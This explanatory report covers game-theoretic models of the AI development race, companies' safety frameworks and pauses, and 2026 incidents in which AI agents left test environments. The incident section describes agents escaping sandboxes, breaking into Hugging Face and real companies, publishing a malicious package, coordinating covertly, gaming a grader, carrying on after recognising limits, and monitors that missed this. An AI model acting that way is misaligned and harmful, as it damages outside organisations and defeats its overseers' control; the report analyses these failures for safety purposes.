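With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 1/5 and face an 80% chance. Armstrong and colleagues have similar formulas for teams that know more, and with μ = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
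| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know least about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close rival behind it will cut safety to stay ahead. Today's developers can compare public benchmark scores, so they are closer to the bottom row, where teams know each other's capabilities, than to the top row, where they know the least. In all three rows, the race is safer when there is less enmity between teams or when μ is higher, which means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

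*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that must divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk but delays arrival. In the model, if the same total budget is spread across more companies, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

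They also find that the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for the firms once the market exceeds a critical size, yet the firms keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. The first table shows a small example of the same trap, with both builders receiving −4.5.

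Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. More resources increase risk when the number of firms is above a critical level, but reduce it when there are fewer, because firms can then have room to invest in safety as well as speed. Restricting chips or money to slow AI could therefore increase risk when there are few competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some value in combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

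The results also bear on Anthropic's claim that careful developers should be among the leaders. Adding another ordinary competitor makes the race more dangerous. A cautious public project could make it safer in some circumstances, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care. To have the same effect, a private company would have to keep spending on safety when its rivals pulled ahead, despite financial pressure to cut back.

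### What rivals can see

Companies can also watch each other and adjust their speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed from moment to moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Pacing in this model means advancing no faster than the threshold rises.

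The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as an effective hazard rate, and on how capability affects profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms level with each other at the threshold cannot sustain pacing, because each would gain by racing.
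- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which falls between them, and both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The leader therefore races, even though slowing down would lower its payoff by only about 1.5%.

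The prospects improve if safety advances faster. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g to 0.9 would lower the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2, and unconditional racing would no longer be stable. A firm loses little by keeping pace with safety when safety moves almost as fast as the firm can. Greater danger also favours pacing here, contrary to Tan's conclusion, because a firm that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

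That expectation works only if each firm knows what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly accelerates gains a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum speed. If the lag is six months and g is one half, the secret lead is three months of full-speed work. The rival cannot close that lead even if it then races too. Pacing fails at low hazard whatever the lag, can survive any lag at high hazard, and can survive only a short lag in much of the range between. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

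Such lags do occur, as with Anthropic's unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten them. An evaluator could report how far a company has progressed without revealing the company's methods, which might address part of Anthropic's objection to publishing METR's evidence.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals made races more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint easier. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival exceeds a shared pace, and the threat of that response can keep both firms to it.

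Repeated decisions help rivals cooperate only under certain conditions. If two sides know how many rounds remain, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, and by the same reasoning neither has a reason to cooperate in any earlier round. With no known end, patient players can cooperate by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. Abraham and colleagues stress that this threat works only if each side can detect the breach. AGI could also end the game, so a company that believes it is about to win has little reason to fear later punishment.

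### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. In the paper's model, three laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

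The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates of what any company will do or how dangerous AI is. Gan takes several from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. He assumes that each laboratory uses half of its computing power for capability research, that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research.

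Gan's formula for the arrival date shows how much time a slower laboratory gains. With his numbers, a laboratory that puts x percent of its computing power into research arrives after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The term in brackets is 2.83 − 1, or 1.83. If the laboratory halves its research share to 25%, the square root is √2, or 1.41. The right side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, about 3.59. Since 2 to the power 1.84 is about 3.59, T is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months.

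Halving the research share adds only about four months of delay, because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing and a smaller share of a larger stock soon provides as much computing power. A rule that limits research to a share of computing power must therefore be very strict to produce a long delay. In Gan's model, the common rule that maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff allows just 0.06%, and the same formula gives a delay of 69 months for that share.

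Why would companies choose 18 months if they would do better together at 69? Gan compares the reduction in danger that would persuade them to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, they accept it if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added up) by 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. Delay costs them only the wait, since one of them still wins the prize. A racing laboratory demands much more, for two reasons:

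- It counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because the other two laboratories bear the rest. This alone triples the requirement to 0.75%.
- It also risks losing the prize. Gan measures how much a head start matters, multiplies that by the number of rivals and by the prize's share of the industry's final value, and gets 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

Together these come to about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

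Gan also runs a milder case with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and refits the other inputs to match:

| | 75% setting | 25% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when three laboratories race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff period when racing | 18 months | 18 months |
| Takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
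| Hazard cut that a racing laboratory requires for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The 48 months come from putting the 0.72% share into the arrival formula. A common rule is still worthwhile in the lower setting, but it reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Capping the delay at 12 months also makes a common rule much less effective. In the 75% setting, the best rule under that cap leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

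In the 75% setting, Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first would close 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If laboratories first had to count all the danger they create, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, compared with 44% in the milder case. These percentages don't measure how much competition drives the race, because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects.

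Part of this result also comes from how Gan set up the model. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then chose a strength for the contest that would make them do so. That strength is modest, since a three-month lead over two level rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 38%. The calculation makes it plausible that a modest commercial advantage could drive a dangerous race, but it cannot show that it does. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength reproduces the assumed behaviour. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, though these are not for a full-speed takeoff.

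#### One company's restraint, and audits without a speed limit

In the 75% setting, if one of the three laboratories cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and this drop is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three to stay slow would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

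Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that a company can slow the race by committing to caution. If it can convince its rivals that it will move cautiously and invest in safety, the rivals should slow down too, and all may be better off. Gan agrees that rivals slow down when a company cuts back enough, but finds the effect too weak to replace a common rule. In his model, a small cutback can even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway. Both models depend on a believable commitment, which a company with rising computing bills may find hard to make.

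Gan also applies the model to the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. He finds that the accord would not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model, because audits don't change the prize or the advantage of arriving early. Making the same audits legally binding would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

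Audits could still make the race safer. If they led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, a slightly larger drop than one laboratory's restraint produces. The laboratories would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan does not model the audits, so a real auditor might do more than these figures suggest by delaying a release or finding a dangerous flaw, but would do less if it produced only paperwork.

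### Where the models could be wrong

**Safety might sell.** Gan leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs, and Armstrong's teams gain nothing commercially from care. Abraham and colleagues allow for income before AGI arrives. Let C be what a side earns in each round when both are careful, F what it earns by accelerating alone, and p the chance that AGI does not arrive in that round. If each side commits to one pace until AGI arrives, careful development is stable when

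(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the earlier example, (0.5 − x)(A − B) was 16, so if the shared cost c is 6, the term in square brackets is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating. At a 50% chance, it has to earn 10 more. Customers who prefer a trustworthy product could hold back a race while AGI seems distant, but their influence weakens as companies start to think it is near.

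Delay might add danger, because existing models stay in use during a pause and can still cause harm. In Gan's main case, one month of delay at the racing pace reduces the hazard by 10.8% through better safety knowledge, but adds 2.6% through longer exposure. The benefit depends on what safety researchers learn in that month. If they learned nothing, only the added exposure would remain, and laboratories would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if capability is already too far ahead of safety, firms gain more by racing on than by waiting for safety to catch up.

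**Companies might share what they learn.** In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would advance all the others, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Three laboratories that were free to choose would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This argument for open research depends on complete and immediate publication. A delay gives the publisher a head start, private research restarts the race, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan also interprets catastrophe as misalignment, so his result leaves out the danger of someone deliberately using published findings to do harm. Releasing a model's parameters, as the main Chinese developers do, does not necessarily reveal the research behind it.

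**A rival might think the risk is small.** Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the same risks. Suppose instead that, in the first table, one company puts the risk at 20% and its rival puts it at 1%. By its own estimate, the rival gets 9 from building alone and 0 from pausing, so it builds. It would also build if it expected the other company to build, because −0.9 is better than −10.8. The worried company knows this. It faces −18 if it builds and −26 if it pauses, so it builds too, even though both could have paused if the rival had shared its estimate.

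People may also differ in ways that these models leave out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe choice earns a higher reward in every round, while the risk builds up and falls only on the winner at the end. Frontier language models followed more extreme policies than people did, and people's choices varied more. A model with identical, perfectly calculating players may therefore overstate how uniformly developers race or hold back.

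Changing a sceptic's mind can matter as much as changing the payoffs. If the rival in the example came to believe that the risk was above 10%, it would prefer to pause if the other company did. An accident that frightened both companies might have this effect, despite Tan's prediction. Each company would still need a way to check that the other had paused.

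## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. The disclosures led to calls for a slowdown, but people disagreed about whether the models or the tests were at fault.

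### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had turned off the safeguards its public products use to block hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal service.

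About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The first warning signs appeared during training, two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 8 May an agent that could not open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to get online by attacking the package service. Four days later another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began posting their own there.

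| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of the messages and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
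| 8–13 July | Found another way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents going online without permission.

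The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and roughly two and a half of those days were inside its systems. By 28 July, OpenAI had also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

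OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

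Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would grade them. OpenAI had first thought they were looking for solutions to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they hoped to find a way to fool it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags, without attacking anyone.

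OpenAI has since stopped training the research model, removed the package service from its research environment, restricted outbound connections and moved risky work into stronger sandboxes. It now monitors agents' written reasoning during training and testing, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The rule on pausing may matter more, because staff did receive an alert in June and decided to let the test continue.

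### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

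All three incidents occurred in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of their test environment to reach the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs, it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

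Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and first tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could sign up for email. It then found a free email service that did not require a phone number. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to reach the company's database.

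An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of tests that its first search had missed. In one of them, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the break-in. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

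The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no escape from the sandbox and no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Anthropic described its changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new monitor blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution. They must also tell the model what it may attack, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that could turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").

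### Faulty tests or models that overstep

Anthropic initially viewed its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributes them to the configuration mistake rather than "a model deciding to break out". The blogger Willison (2026) thought the OpenAI and Anthropic cases were becoming "something of a pattern". But the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

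Security failed at both companies. A properly sealed environment would have kept Claude off the internet, and OpenAI could have stopped its test in June. Poor security explains how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them. If the attacks came from mistakes about where the models were or what they were allowed to do, accurate information should make the models stop. If the models put the task ahead of their operators' limits, they should sometimes carry on after recognising a limit, including outside hacking tests.

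OpenAI's agents often recognised the limits set for them and carried on. Their instructions permitted them to exploit only one specified weakness in the target program, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that declined to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

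The design of the test made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its public products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

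Still, similar behaviour appeared in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, like the spreadsheet task in May. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no button to set it, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. OpenAI's training process rewarded such successes, and agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the research model's training runs went on.

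Anthropic's incidents are harder to interpret because the company had given its models false information. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic conceded that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It had since restarted the models from different points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw.

Mythos 5 continued its attack even when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic therefore suspects that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

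Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clear instructions about its targets might have prevented much of the harm. In July Anthropic had found it encouraging that the research model stopped by itself. Later experiments suggest that its stopping was partly luck, because the model carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always said first that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

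Anthropic also tested whether training could produce this kind of behaviour by training a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The model had misbehaved less before this training. The experiment makes flawed training a plausible cause of the summer's incidents, but Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning.

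The published reports are evidence that capable agents sometimes exceed limits they have recognised in order to complete a task or raise a score. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's agents, weaker for Mythos 5, and weaker still for Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company but assumed it was a permitted target. The reports do not establish how often agents would do this in ordinary use, with safeguards on and tasks they can complete.

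These incidents do not show that the models had ambitions of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises. OpenAI's agents are a more complicated case, because some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others, which a simple desire for a high score does not explain. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised teamwork grew out of training that rewarded them for working together through an approved tool.

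The OpenAI incident was at most a temporary loss of control. Hugging Face shut the agents out after finding them, and OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. But OpenAI's earlier repairs had kept the agents off the internet for only a few days. The attack also slowed partly by chance. Many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process had shut them down.

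Some of the evidence is hard to check. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not catch it lying about the records but could not rule out that it had. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the account relies on OpenAI's own analysis. The Indian Express noted that METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, in a study separate from its November report on the company's pace of research.

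Monitoring may also become less reliable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted it was in a simulation and they too treated this as true. The company warns that monitoring gets harder as models advance.

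## The companies' own rules for slowing or stopping

OpenAI made its boldest promise about slowing down in its 2018 charter, before it had a product to sell. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

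A company that kept this promise would give up the contest for first place, which accounts for most of the racing in Gan's main case. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and it has never announced that one met the condition. The clause also offers little guidance when two companies are roughly level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first and the promise has lapsed.

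The rules that companies have written since then are more detailed and mostly concern their own models.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or to a halt. The company describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company must have safeguards in place, such as filters on dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model. Designated people decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the release or, under stricter rules, stops developing the model.

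METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies. It lists conditions for halting development in eight of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none in those of Amazon, xAI, Cohere or Naver. All twelve policies include provisions for updates, so any of the companies can change its own rules.

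The three most relevant documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in several fields |
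| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | An internal governance body |
| If safeguards are not ready | Must delay in two specified competitive situations | No release at "High" capability, no further development at "Critical" | No broad release |
| Role of rivals | Their position and safety measures determine whether Anthropic must delay | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system | Security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

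### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This promise applied whatever other companies did.

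Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The company said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits over more than two years (Anthropic, 2026). In the new policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

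Anthropic's policy now separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It publishes its own safety goals in a roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve models it calls highly capable, meaning they have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

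- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can do so, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions. It will delay until it does.

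Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic may still pause in that case, and since April it has stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has not promised to. But this commits the company only to considering a pause, so nobody outside it can hold it to pausing.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles the stag hunt, a game that depends on trust between players, but an unconditional promise can help companies build that trust. In the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan, believable restraint by one company slows its rivals, though only weakly in Gan's. Neither result supports the idea that a company makes the world less safe by pausing alone, but neither model includes the safety research that a leading company might have to give up.

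A sceptic could also conclude from the timing that Anthropic loosened its rules just as they were about to matter. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its old threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. However, crossing the old threshold would have required the company to explain in writing the risks of misaligned models and how it had reduced them, which is less drastic than a pause. Anthropic also says that listing safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

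Anthropic offered more disclosure to offset its weaker promises about stopping. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models are just as risky. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

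Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They can publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI's framework has a more explicit stopping rule. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

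OpenAI added an exception for competition in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists OpenAI's conditions for doing so. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the changes OpenAI can make, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

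The same revision removed mass manipulation from the list of risks that could trigger the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put this change in its headline. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the revision for addressing misaligned models inside the company. But it found that OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

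OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, points out that safety and security decisions are the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept full control after the company restructured. The nonprofit is therefore ultimately answerable for the decision to keep the ExploitGym test running in June.

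Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptable) before any model goes into broad use. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that some of its monitoring tools are unfinished and that its security measures provide their full benefit only if other developers adopt similar ones. The last point is a milder form of Anthropic's argument about acting alone.

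In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some fields to its Frontier Safety Framework, according to an update to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered these levels and a stronger security standard improvements, but criticised the new governance section as thin and the framework as a whole for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

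Microsoft has taken a different approach and written rules for the models themselves. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than break the rules to finish it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did the opposite. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of whether models trained on it would obey. The company planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

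### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made its best-known decision to hold back a model in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It cited the model's leap in hacking ability and set up a programme called Project Glasswing to let those organisations find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

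None of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is specifically about hacking, so the policy did not clearly require the restraint the company showed. The restriction was also temporary. Defenders had about two months before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

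After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a longer, two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful actions) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested smaller models. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

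OpenAI's second reason for caution was its decision on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary.

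This was nearly a direct test of the framework's most demanding rule. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, including a significant number of training and evaluation jobs, and let the rest continue. It was writing those requirements during the same weeks. A halt that lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards can therefore end as soon as the company specifies them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after raising the alarm.

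The rule did slow Astra, but it slowed OpenAI as a whole much less, because the company's researchers moved other work onto most of the idle chips.

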